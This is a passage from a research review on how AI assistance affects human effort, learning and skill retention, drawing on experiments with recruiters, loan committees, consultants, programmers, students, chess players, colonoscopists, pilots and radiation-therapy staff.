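The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The share of correct decisions was only one percentage point lower with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The difference is larger on the score that also counts recruiters' confidence, but is borderline (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

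Recruiters with good AI did about two percentage points better than those with none, though this too could be chance. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), a critique of the experiment, quotes a popular book by Ethan Mollick that wrongly says they made worse decisions. Collins's main objection is that recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed the 85% AI without paying any attention. By overriding it, they brought the result down to 74%.

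Collins also points out that the instructions said the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". The experiment therefore can't show whether recruiters responded to the accuracy figures or to the wording. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

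Recruiters who had worked with AI advice in hiring before spent 16 extra seconds per application with the 75% AI, compared with 7 for the others. They also gained less from the near-perfect AI: their accuracy rose by 8 percentage points, compared with 14 for the others. Experience apparently made people more willing to trust their own judgement, which may help with a weak AI but does harm with an excellent one. However, the paper does not test whether these differences between subgroups could be due to chance.

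The extra time also shrank with practice. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent 12 seconds longer than the group without AI in the first half of the 32 applications, and 8 seconds longer in the second. The experiment was too short to show whether a weaker AI would keep anyone alert for months.

The paper is unpublished, and its algorithms are much older and simpler than today's AI. Software engineers built them to predict maths scores from survey data in an earlier experiment. Most importantly, every recruiter made the final decision, so the experiment provides no evidence on what happens when the AI decides.

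### Loan committees that worked harder with a score

In Paravisini and Schoar's randomised trial at BancaMia, by contrast, credit scores raised effort. The trial covered 1,421 loan applications at eight branches over four months, and a research assistant timed each committee's discussion.

Committees spent 4.7 minutes on an application without a score and about 0.76 minutes (16%) longer with one, after adjusting for differences between applications. The increase came mainly from applications that took a long time anyway. The score made no clear difference to the quickest quarter, but it added about 0.4 minutes at the median and 0.7 minutes at the 75th percentile. Committees also reached more decisions with a score, so they were probably using the extra time to work through hard cases.

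The unadjusted comparison is less convincing than the adjusted one. Committees that saw the score from the start took 0.45 minutes longer than those without a score, which could be chance (*p* = 0.16). The increase in time is clearer for committees that first made an interim decision, but they had two decisions to make.

The score raised effort here, whereas a better AI seemed to lower it among the recruiters. One reason may be that a recruiter could adopt the AI's answer without further thought, while a committee that knew the estimated risk of default still had to settle how much to lend and for how long. Committees mostly decided these terms rather than whether to lend at all. Without scores, they rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided.

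The committees' bonuses may also have mattered, because members received the same credit for a loan whether they approved it themselves or passed it to a regional manager. They therefore lost nothing by leaving hard cases to someone else. A score that everyone in the room could see may have given them a reason to work on these cases, either by making it harder to justify passing them on or by making members less afraid of being blamed for a bad loan.

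There is some evidence that the extra care helped. During the trial, the share of loans that defaulted fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to similar branches outside it, although this result is only weakly significant. It is unclear how long the effort would have lasted. By the third month, committees decided as many applications without a score as with one. Paravisini and Schoar think that members had learned to guess the score from the file.

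### Consultants on a task the AI got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on product ideas, a task the AI did well. The other 373 advised a fictional chief executive on which brand had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in interview notes, although a spreadsheet appeared to contain everything they needed. The experimenters designed this task so that the AI would get it wrong if a consultant simply gave it the instructions and the files.

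The consultants were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training course on how to use it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Time spent (minutes) | 38 | 31 | 26 |

Both AI groups worked faster and were wrong more often. Training seems to have reduced correct answers further, although the difference between the two AI groups is only weakly significant (*p* = 0.08). The consultants had good reason to try hard, because the top 20% would have their performance reported to their supervisors and the bottom 5% would lose a form of recognition that counted towards their annual bonus.

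The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from spring 2023. Current models are far more capable, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to the effect of AI today. The experiment is still useful evidence of how skilled people behave when an AI is confidently wrong, but it includes only one such task, and the consultants always had the final say.

Time is also a poor measure of effort here, because an AI that drafts text saves time even if its user checks every line. Consultants with AI also finished sooner on product ideas, and the quality of that work rose by about 30%. The 7 to 12 minutes saved on the brand task therefore do not show how much less carefully people read the interviews.

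### Saving effort or failing to pay attention?

Someone who makes less effort when they have an AI to help may be making a sensible choice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept the AI's answer or put in the effort to solve the problem. Suppose the person would be right 85% of the time and the AI 80%, a right answer is worth 1 to the person, and the effort of solving the problem subtracts 0.1. Accepting the AI's answer is then worth 0.80 and solving the problem is worth 0.75, so the person is better off accepting even though the AI is less accurate. The employer loses five percentage points of accuracy, but could recover them by making right answers worth more to the employee.

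Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for a different problem, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking carefully. People may follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. They do worse by their own standards and would have wanted to check if they had noticed the need. A larger bonus may not help someone who does not realise they have stopped paying attention.

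To tell a sensible saving of effort from a lapse of attention, an experiment has to show what the person would have lost and gained by making the effort. Fehr and colleagues can do this because they set how many points effort cost and asked players what they expected of each other. Many players held back effort even though this lowered their expected earnings. For example, when an agent without the decision right expected the principal to be informed half the time, an effort of 5 would cost 0.06 points and bring in 0.75 points on average, yet between 29% and 50% of such choices were zero. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people wanted to avoid the regret of making an effort and then being overruled. The players chose their effort deliberately, so this was not a lapse of attention, but it was not a sensible saving either.

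The recruiter experiment only partly separates the two, because it didn't measure how much recruiters valued an extra ten seconds. But unaided recruiters were right 72% of the time, so anyone with the AI that was 85% accurate could have saved effort and been more accurate by following it. If only correct decisions count, inattention therefore can't explain why this group did so much worse than its AI.

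The consultants' mistakes look more like automation bias, because people who were usually right on their own accepted a wrong answer and risked their standing at work. But other explanations are possible. The consultants could not know beforehand that the AI would fail on this task, and relying on it would have helped them with the product ideas. They may also have read carefully and found the AI's reasoning persuasive. Even among wrong recommendations, graders who did not know the right answer rated those made with AI as more coherent. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenters would have had to record whether people opened and used the interview notes.

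Committees at BancaMia spent more time when they had the score, so they did not use it to do less work. The time data do not show whether the extra minutes were worth it to the members.

### How much of this evidence is about the decision right?

Of these experiments, only the card game varies who decides. Angst and Borowiecki also based a laboratory experiment on Aghion and Tirole's model, to study how receiving the decision right affects motivation, but it too concerns authority between people. In the three workplace experiments, a person or a committee could always reject what the AI or the score suggested. None of them includes the central arrangement in Athey and colleagues' model, where the AI decides and the employee's findings count only if the AI fails.

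There is therefore very little direct evidence on how people respond to losing a decision to an AI, and applying the card game's results to AI involves some guesswork. If people resent being overruled by another person because it feels like a slight, they may mind less when software does it, and their effort would fall less. If they stop trying because their work is likely to be wasted, it should make no difference who overrules them. The card game's players also only exchanged points for a chance of getting information, which is much simpler than staying alert through a day of loan applications.

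Evidence from inside firms is hard to collect because researchers lack a good way to measure who decides. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of research on AI in the workplace, found no validated measure of how a firm divides decision rights between people and AI. Existing surveys measure how much autonomy workers feel they have, or how much of a task the technology performs. In one manufacturing study described in the review, workers' sense of control over AI-influenced decisions was the best predictor of whether they stayed engaged with the AI tools. This is consistent with the effort argument, but workers can feel in control without having the right to decide, and they can use an AI tool keenly without checking what it produces.

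## Do learners fail to build skill when AI does the work?

People who make less effort may also learn less. A new loan officer who leaves every difficult file to the AI could approve the right loans for a year and still be unable to recognise a bad one, which would be a case of never-skilling.

Everyday results show what the officer and the AI achieve together, so they don't show whether the officer is building skill. To test that properly, researchers need to take the AI away and compare the learner with people who never had it. Suppose two recruits each judge 50% of sample files correctly when they start. A month later, working without AI, the one who trained with it gets 60% right and the one who trained alone gets 70%. Comparing the first recruit only with their starting score would show the improvement but miss the ten-point shortfall against the second.

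### Completing the task without learning from it

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran such a test with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran and a program that retrieved records and handled missing ones. All of them had instructions and web search, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on how Trio works, what pieces of code do and why others fail.

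The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper's headline "17%" is therefore a gap in percentage points, and the AI group's score was about a quarter lower. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.01), but with 26 people in each group, the paper's figures are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

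In return, the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, everyone in the AI group completed both programs, while four people in the other group did not.

The gap was widest on questions about faulty code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the task, compared with one for the typical AI user. The group without AI also ran into more errors involving Trio's central ideas. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing their errors. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience, so never-skilling may also affect experienced staff who have to learn something new.

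AI users differed greatly in how much they learned. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted most of them into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
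| Left all the code to the AI | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the code to the AI | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. This doesn't prove that AI is harmless to people who ask good questions, because participants chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been keener or better programmers. The group without AI also included people who would have copied the code if they could. It seems clear that physical effort isn't enough to build skill, because people who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

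### An assistant that gives answers and one that gives hints

A larger trial randomly varied the assistant's design. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, worked with nearly a thousand mathematics students at a high school in Turkey. Four times in one term, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on set problems, then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

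Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat assistant much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used the same GPT-4 model but had instructions to offer hints without revealing the answer. Teachers had also given GPT Tutor a correct solution and a list of common mistakes for each problem.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the average scores of the group without AI and the estimated effects of each assistant. The results below combine these figures.

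| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with any AI available | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam score, without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

In relative terms, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have missed the harm. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made no clear difference to exam scores, where its true effect probably lies between a loss of three percentage points and a gain of two. Its safeguards prevented most of the harm, but the large improvement in practice did not lead to a clear gain in mathematical skill.

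GPT Base could have harmed students by teaching them its mistakes, a problem that Singh and colleagues call "mis-skilling" and list alongside never-skilling. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors clearly lowered practice scores, but students did not do clearly worse on exam problems that matched the ones it had got wrong. The researchers conclude that the main problem was that students used it as a crutch. If so, a current model that rarely fails at school mathematics could still hold students back.

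Singh and colleagues argue that workers build skill best with an AI that mostly works but occasionally fails. In their model, a failure gives the worker practice at doing the task alone. But GPT Base still produced an answer when it failed, so a student who trusted it got no such practice.

The students misjudged how AI had affected their learning and exam performance. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. A firm that asks its trainees whether AI is helping them learn may therefore get the wrong answer.

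### Asking for help despite knowing the cost

People may overuse AI even when they know that it harms their learning. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Stefanos Poulidis describes a study of this that he ran with Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, who also led the mathematics trial. They gave chess players 12 weeks of online training with AI. All received automatic tips at key moments, but a randomly chosen group could also press a button for help whenever they liked. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the 216 participants were chess-club members with at least a year's training, and about half were 18 or younger.

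Players with the button improved by 30% and the others by 64%. The gap remained when the researchers retested the players some weeks after the training. Use of the button rose from about five requests a game in the first week to 11 in the last. Players knew this was a problem. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on", as Knowledge at Wharton reports.

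The harm came mainly from requests for help on positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference, presumably because the player would have learned little from them. Stronger players were no better at resisting the urge to ask for help. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study were still harmed, but less.

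Players with the button also completed 24% fewer games, and many said that using it made the training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing fewer games would by itself have reduced their gain from 64% to about 49%. That drop is a little under half of the difference between the groups, and the rest would come from learning less in each game. The study can't show whether AI training is better or worse than training without AI, because both groups had the automatic tips.

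The chess players noticed what they were doing and knew it would hurt them, so they were neither sensibly saving effort nor failing to pay attention. Fudenberg and Levine (2026) model this kind of temptation in *Taking the Easy Way Out*. An extra option normally cannot make people worse off, because they can ignore it. But if ignoring AI takes effortful self-control, its availability can reduce a researcher's welfare even if they never use it. Fudenberg and Levine also find that AI may sometimes lead people to acquire more skill.

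In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who controls how much they use AI protects their own skill better than a manager who will soon leave would. The chess results suggest that some workers would also choose badly, even by their own standards.

A small cost may discourage some requests for AI help. In a logic puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse when they no longer had it, but this may be because people who find the puzzles hard are more likely to ask.

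### What is left after 45 days?

Tests taken minutes after a task may miss later forgetting. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) asked 120 business students at a Brazilian university to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI. He randomly assigned half of them to use ChatGPT and told the others to avoid AI. On a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the others 68.5%.

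Part of this gap reflects study time. ChatGPT users reported studying for 3.2 hours and the others for 5.8, and adjusting for this difference reduces the gap from 11 points to 6.5. The adjustment is only a rough guide, because students decided how long to study after they knew whether they could use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also had 2.6 more hours for other things, and a firm might consider that time worth an 11-point lower quiz score.

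The trial has several other weaknesses:

- Only 85 of the 120 students took the final test.
- Nobody checked whether the other group really avoided AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of people broke such a rule. If that happened here, the true gap is probably larger.
- Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all of them. Many questions may have been about things that a student had only heard in a classmate's talk.
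- There was no test at the start of the 45 days. Barcaui's graph shows ChatGPT users forgetting faster, but it assumes that both groups began with perfect knowledge. They may have forgotten at the same rate after learning less.

### When AI helps people learn

Other trials have found the opposite effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. Everyone then took a test without it.

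The students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged about 56%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. The essays they then wrote without AI were also clearer and more relevant to the question, even though AI had barely improved their first essays. These gains are modest. The first test had five questions, so 6.7 points is a third of a question. Some students broke the rules on that test, but Contractor and Reyes find that this explains little of the effect.

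The benefits again varied with how people used the AI. About half of the users mainly asked it to explain things, and their higher test scores lasted. About a third had it do the writing. Their first essays were better, but the improvement was gone a week later.

Learners can also benefit from explanations that AI prepares in advance. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people practised mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those with no help. Help written by human tutors produced somewhat smaller gains, but the difference could be due to chance. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2025) reports benefits from interactive homework in schools.

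The best-known workplace evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied customer service staff using an AI that suggested replies. The AI helped them resolve 15% more problems on average, as Shen and Tamkin note. When the system went down, staff who had been using it kept some of their gains, which suggests that they had learned from the suggestions.

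During an outage, staff do real work without the AI, which is closer to the situation a firm cares about than a quiz is. But an outage is a weaker test than a randomised trial, because staff also improve with ordinary experience and the conversations during an outage may be unusual. The job also suits learning from examples, because staff see a suggested reply many times a day and soon find out how the customer reacts, whereas a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a recommendation was right.

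### What decides whether AI helps or harms?

Shen and Tamkin found that people learned less with AI, while Contractor and Reyes found that they learned more, even though both trials used GPT-4o. A likely reason is that the AI took over different parts of the work. With AI, Contractor and Reyes's students spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, which gave them more time to learn the subject they were tested on. In Shen and Tamkin's Trio experiment, AI removed many of the errors that would have taught people what the quiz covered.

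Similarly, a recruit at a bank may have more time to study an applicant's business if AI writes up the credit report, but if AI makes the assessment, the recruit loses the practice that would teach them to assess applicants.

Learners probably also build more skill if they try to answer before seeing the AI's answer. They can then compare the two and find their mistakes, whereas someone who sees the AI's answer first has no attempt of their own to correct. The results on GPT Tutor and the chess button fit this idea, but neither trial tested it directly. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in withholding answers and in having correct solutions, and the chess trial varied access to help without requiring anyone to choose a move first.

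A third factor is what help the learner would have without AI. Aouad and colleagues suggest that AI tutoring may be highly beneficial where human tutors are scarce and harmful elsewhere. A recruit whose manager never has time to explain a decision could gain from an AI that does, while one with an attentive mentor might lose by asking the AI instead.

The choice of AI model may matter less than how students use it. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found no significant difference between model versions. The effect also did not clearly depend on the subject, the type of task or the length of the study. However, these broad categories can hide whether the AI explained the work or did it, since students can use the same model for the same task in either way.

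### Can an hour of practice tell us about years of work?

These trials lasted between about an hour and 12 weeks, while judgement at work can take years to develop. Small losses could add up over many tasks, or learners could catch up when they meet the same problem again. Shen and Tamkin's participants got a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as possible. They would have had more reason to learn Trio if their jobs depended on it, though a junior with a deadline may face similar pressure to finish quickly.

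Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses in skill with newer AI tools that write code with even less human participation. The participants in their study had to type questions into a chat window, and some spent minutes deciding what to ask.

Two studies cover longer periods, but neither is an experiment. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed more of a pattern associated with AI use improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite contests. The paper's explanation is that qualifying for such contests selects people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. If firms could select recruits equally well, average losses among students would be a poor guide to losses among staff.

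Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used ten years of data on 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online mathematics course. They conclude that generative AI reduced the time students spent on problems and how much they learned. Their data cover far more learning than any of the trials, but other things also changed over those ten years, such as schooling during the pandemic.

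*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that better evidence is hard to get because experiments can measure what people learn only on a small scale, and records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learned. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves a widespread loss of learning.

The skills tested in these trials also differ from the judgement an employer needs. Most of the tests had known answers, but a loan officer has to decide whether an unusual business is sound and when to reject the AI's recommendation, and may not find out for years whether those decisions were right. The questions about faulty code in the Trio quiz come closest to this because people had to find what was wrong with existing work. Worryingly, AI users fell furthest behind the other group on these questions, but finding a fault in twenty lines of code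 is still much simpler than finding one in a business plan.

None of the trials varied who had the final say. The programmers and students could always reject what the AI gave them, and many copied it anyway. Giving a junior officer the final say over a loan therefore doesn't ensure that the officer practises judging loans. To protect learning, a bank might have to withhold the AI's recommendation until the officer has judged the loan, which it could do whether the officer or the AI makes the final decision.

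## Do experienced professionals lose skill they already have?

A loan officer who learned the job before the AI arrived already has the judgement that a recruit may fail to build, but may lose it if they now get less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes over the routine cases that keep people in practice and leaves them the rare hard ones. As Singh and colleagues summarise her argument, more reliable systems leave operators less able to intervene when those systems fail.

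Suppose an officer used to judge 1,000 applications a year, 50 of them difficult. If an AI settles the 950 easy ones, the officer gets a twentieth of the former practice, all of it on hard cases. If the AI improves and settles 990, the officer judges ten a year. Armies have long had a similar problem. According to MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real.

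A loan officer who does worse without the AI than before it arrived may have lost the ability to spot a bad loan, or may still have it but be looking less carefully, which is easier to reverse.

### Doctors who found fewer growths without AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. As part of a separate trial, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it.

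The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues compared their unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the AI.

| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
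| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell at all four centres and by 6 percentage points overall, though the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. However, they found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the growths they missed may mostly have been less dangerous.

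### Was the AI responsible?

All the centres introduced the AI within three weeks of each other, and there was no comparison group without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the drop in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the later patients. They could not adjust for every difference, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

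The number of diagnostic colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may not have been busier overall, since they no longer did screening examinations, but Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the new patients may have differed from the earlier ones. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors were rushing. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

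The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, down from 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, although randomised trials had found that such AI raises detection by about 8 points. If doctors had only become worse at working without AI, their results with it should have been better than before. A change in patients or working conditions would explain why detection was lower both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups had also grown used to it and did worse without it. Their data cannot show which explanation is right, and the drop to 25.3% could be due to chance.

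The published letters about the study raised a different objection. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may be reallocating skill. If AI reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that the field now needed rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real.

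### Lost ability or less attention?

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI makes doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, which describes effort more than skill. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also said that doctors may have been putting less effort into their own decisions.

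Bainbridge's argument depends on a loss of practice, but these doctors still did 648 unaided diagnostic examinations in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first. They did lose the practice that screening examinations would have given them. Even so, it would be surprising if people with decades of experience forgot so much in three months.

Another possibility is a change of habit. In one of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had AI, and worry that doctors wait for the AI's markers instead of searching systematically. Doctors with this habit might also search less on days without AI, but might return to their old way of searching if the AI were permanently removed.

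Budzyń and colleagues cite similar evidence from a breast-screening experiment by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. Expecting help cannot erase an ability, so the readers were probably looking less carefully. But the Polish doctors knew when their AI was off, so they were not expecting its help on the days that Budzyń and colleagues compared.

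### What happened after doctors gave up the AI?

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after a period with AI. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven between 100 and 1,000. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

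| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did clearly better or worse after the AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a lasting fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

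The experienced doctors didn't benefit from the AI, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning. Their examinations in the last phase took place an average of 17 months after those in the first, long enough for ordinary experience to hide a loss of skill. The measure also left out the smallest growths, which AI may help most to find, and the doctors estimated size by eye.

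Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect may disappear once doctors stop using it altogether. The Norwegian study has no unaided examinations from the period of AI use, so it cannot show whether its doctors also did worse without AI then. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) challenges the Polish result more directly. At one centre, half of the examination rooms had AI, and 53 doctors worked both with and without it for three years (the number of doctors is from the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Okumura and colleagues analysed 4,712 examinations, matching patients in rooms with AI to similar patients in rooms without it. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived kept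 improving in the rooms without it. The others showed no clear change.

This is reassuring, but gains from three years of experience could again hide a modest loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that the research team included developers of the AI. (The editorial also says that the decline among the Polish doctors was greatest for the less experienced, although all 19 were very experienced.) The patient groups were also imperfectly matched, as doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the equally large group with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team attributes this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients.

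*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, by Budzyń and colleagues. The case for deskilling in medicine so far depends heavily on that result, which later work has not confirmed.

### Which flying skills last?

Aviation has a longer record, though the automation in these studies is much older than today's AI. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and keeping track of where the aircraft was.

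*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who flew regularly but left much of the work to automation. Sixteen airline pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with various systems switched off.

The pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well, although only two ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a system that works out which control movements to make. Without either system, pilots missed 10% of assigned altitudes and 15% of assigned speeds during arrival, compared with 2% and 8% on autopilot. These differences could be due to chance.

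The pilots did worse at navigation. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, only one of the 16 completed the flight without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point at which a pilot who cannot see the runway must abandon the landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. All the pilots had originally received considerable training in this kind of navigation, but none still practised it.

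Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of them. All 16 pilots noticed a problem with the altimeter, but five didn't check it against the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half the group set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better. Their training may have covered only a few familiar faults.

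These tests measured unaided performance, and the pilots knew researchers were observing them, so lack of effort is a less likely explanation than in the Polish study. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they inferred a loss from the pilots' training and from the similarity to the 1971 results. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing unusual faults.

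Attention also seems to matter. Pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer handled navigation, and 5% when they did it themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. However, the correlation comes from only 16 people, and inattentive pilots might make more errors even if they had lost no skill.

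Handling skills may also be less secure than these results imply. Casner and colleagues cite Ebbatson and co-authors (2010), who found some deterioration. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that too much automation reduces pilots' manual skill.

A loan officer's judgement is more like navigation and fault diagnosis than handling the controls. After years of working with an AI, an officer might still read accounts quickly but be slower to notice inconsistent figures or to think of what else to check.

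### Cancer specialists who felt their intuition fading

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 people at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI for planning radiation treatment. They included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists (who work out how to aim the radiation at a tumour). The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched staff at work in 52 sessions.

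Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly. But after a few months, some staff began to worry about their abilities. One senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting," explaining that he less often sensed immediately that something was wrong with a plan. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

Most of this evidence is self-report, which can understate or overstate a loss of skill. Students in the Turkish mathematics trial didn't notice that AI had harmed their learning, and professionals who fear replacement might exaggerate a loss. Ehsan and colleagues asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI. They managed it, but took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable. The exercise was informal and had no comparison group, so it is only weak evidence of lost ability.

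The researchers also observed lower effort. One dosimetrist, who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand, often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. The plans were still acceptable, so this may have been a sensible way to save time. But making extra plans had also been a form of practice, and doing less of it could lead to a loss of skill later.

Some staff still got practice on difficult cases. A senior doctor ignored the AI's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy because it didn't account for the patient's circumstances. Less experienced colleagues sometimes trusted the AI even on complex cases. One staff member made at least one plan a week without AI to stay in practice. The study suggests that any loss of skill will vary between people who use the same AI, depending on how much of the thinking they still do.

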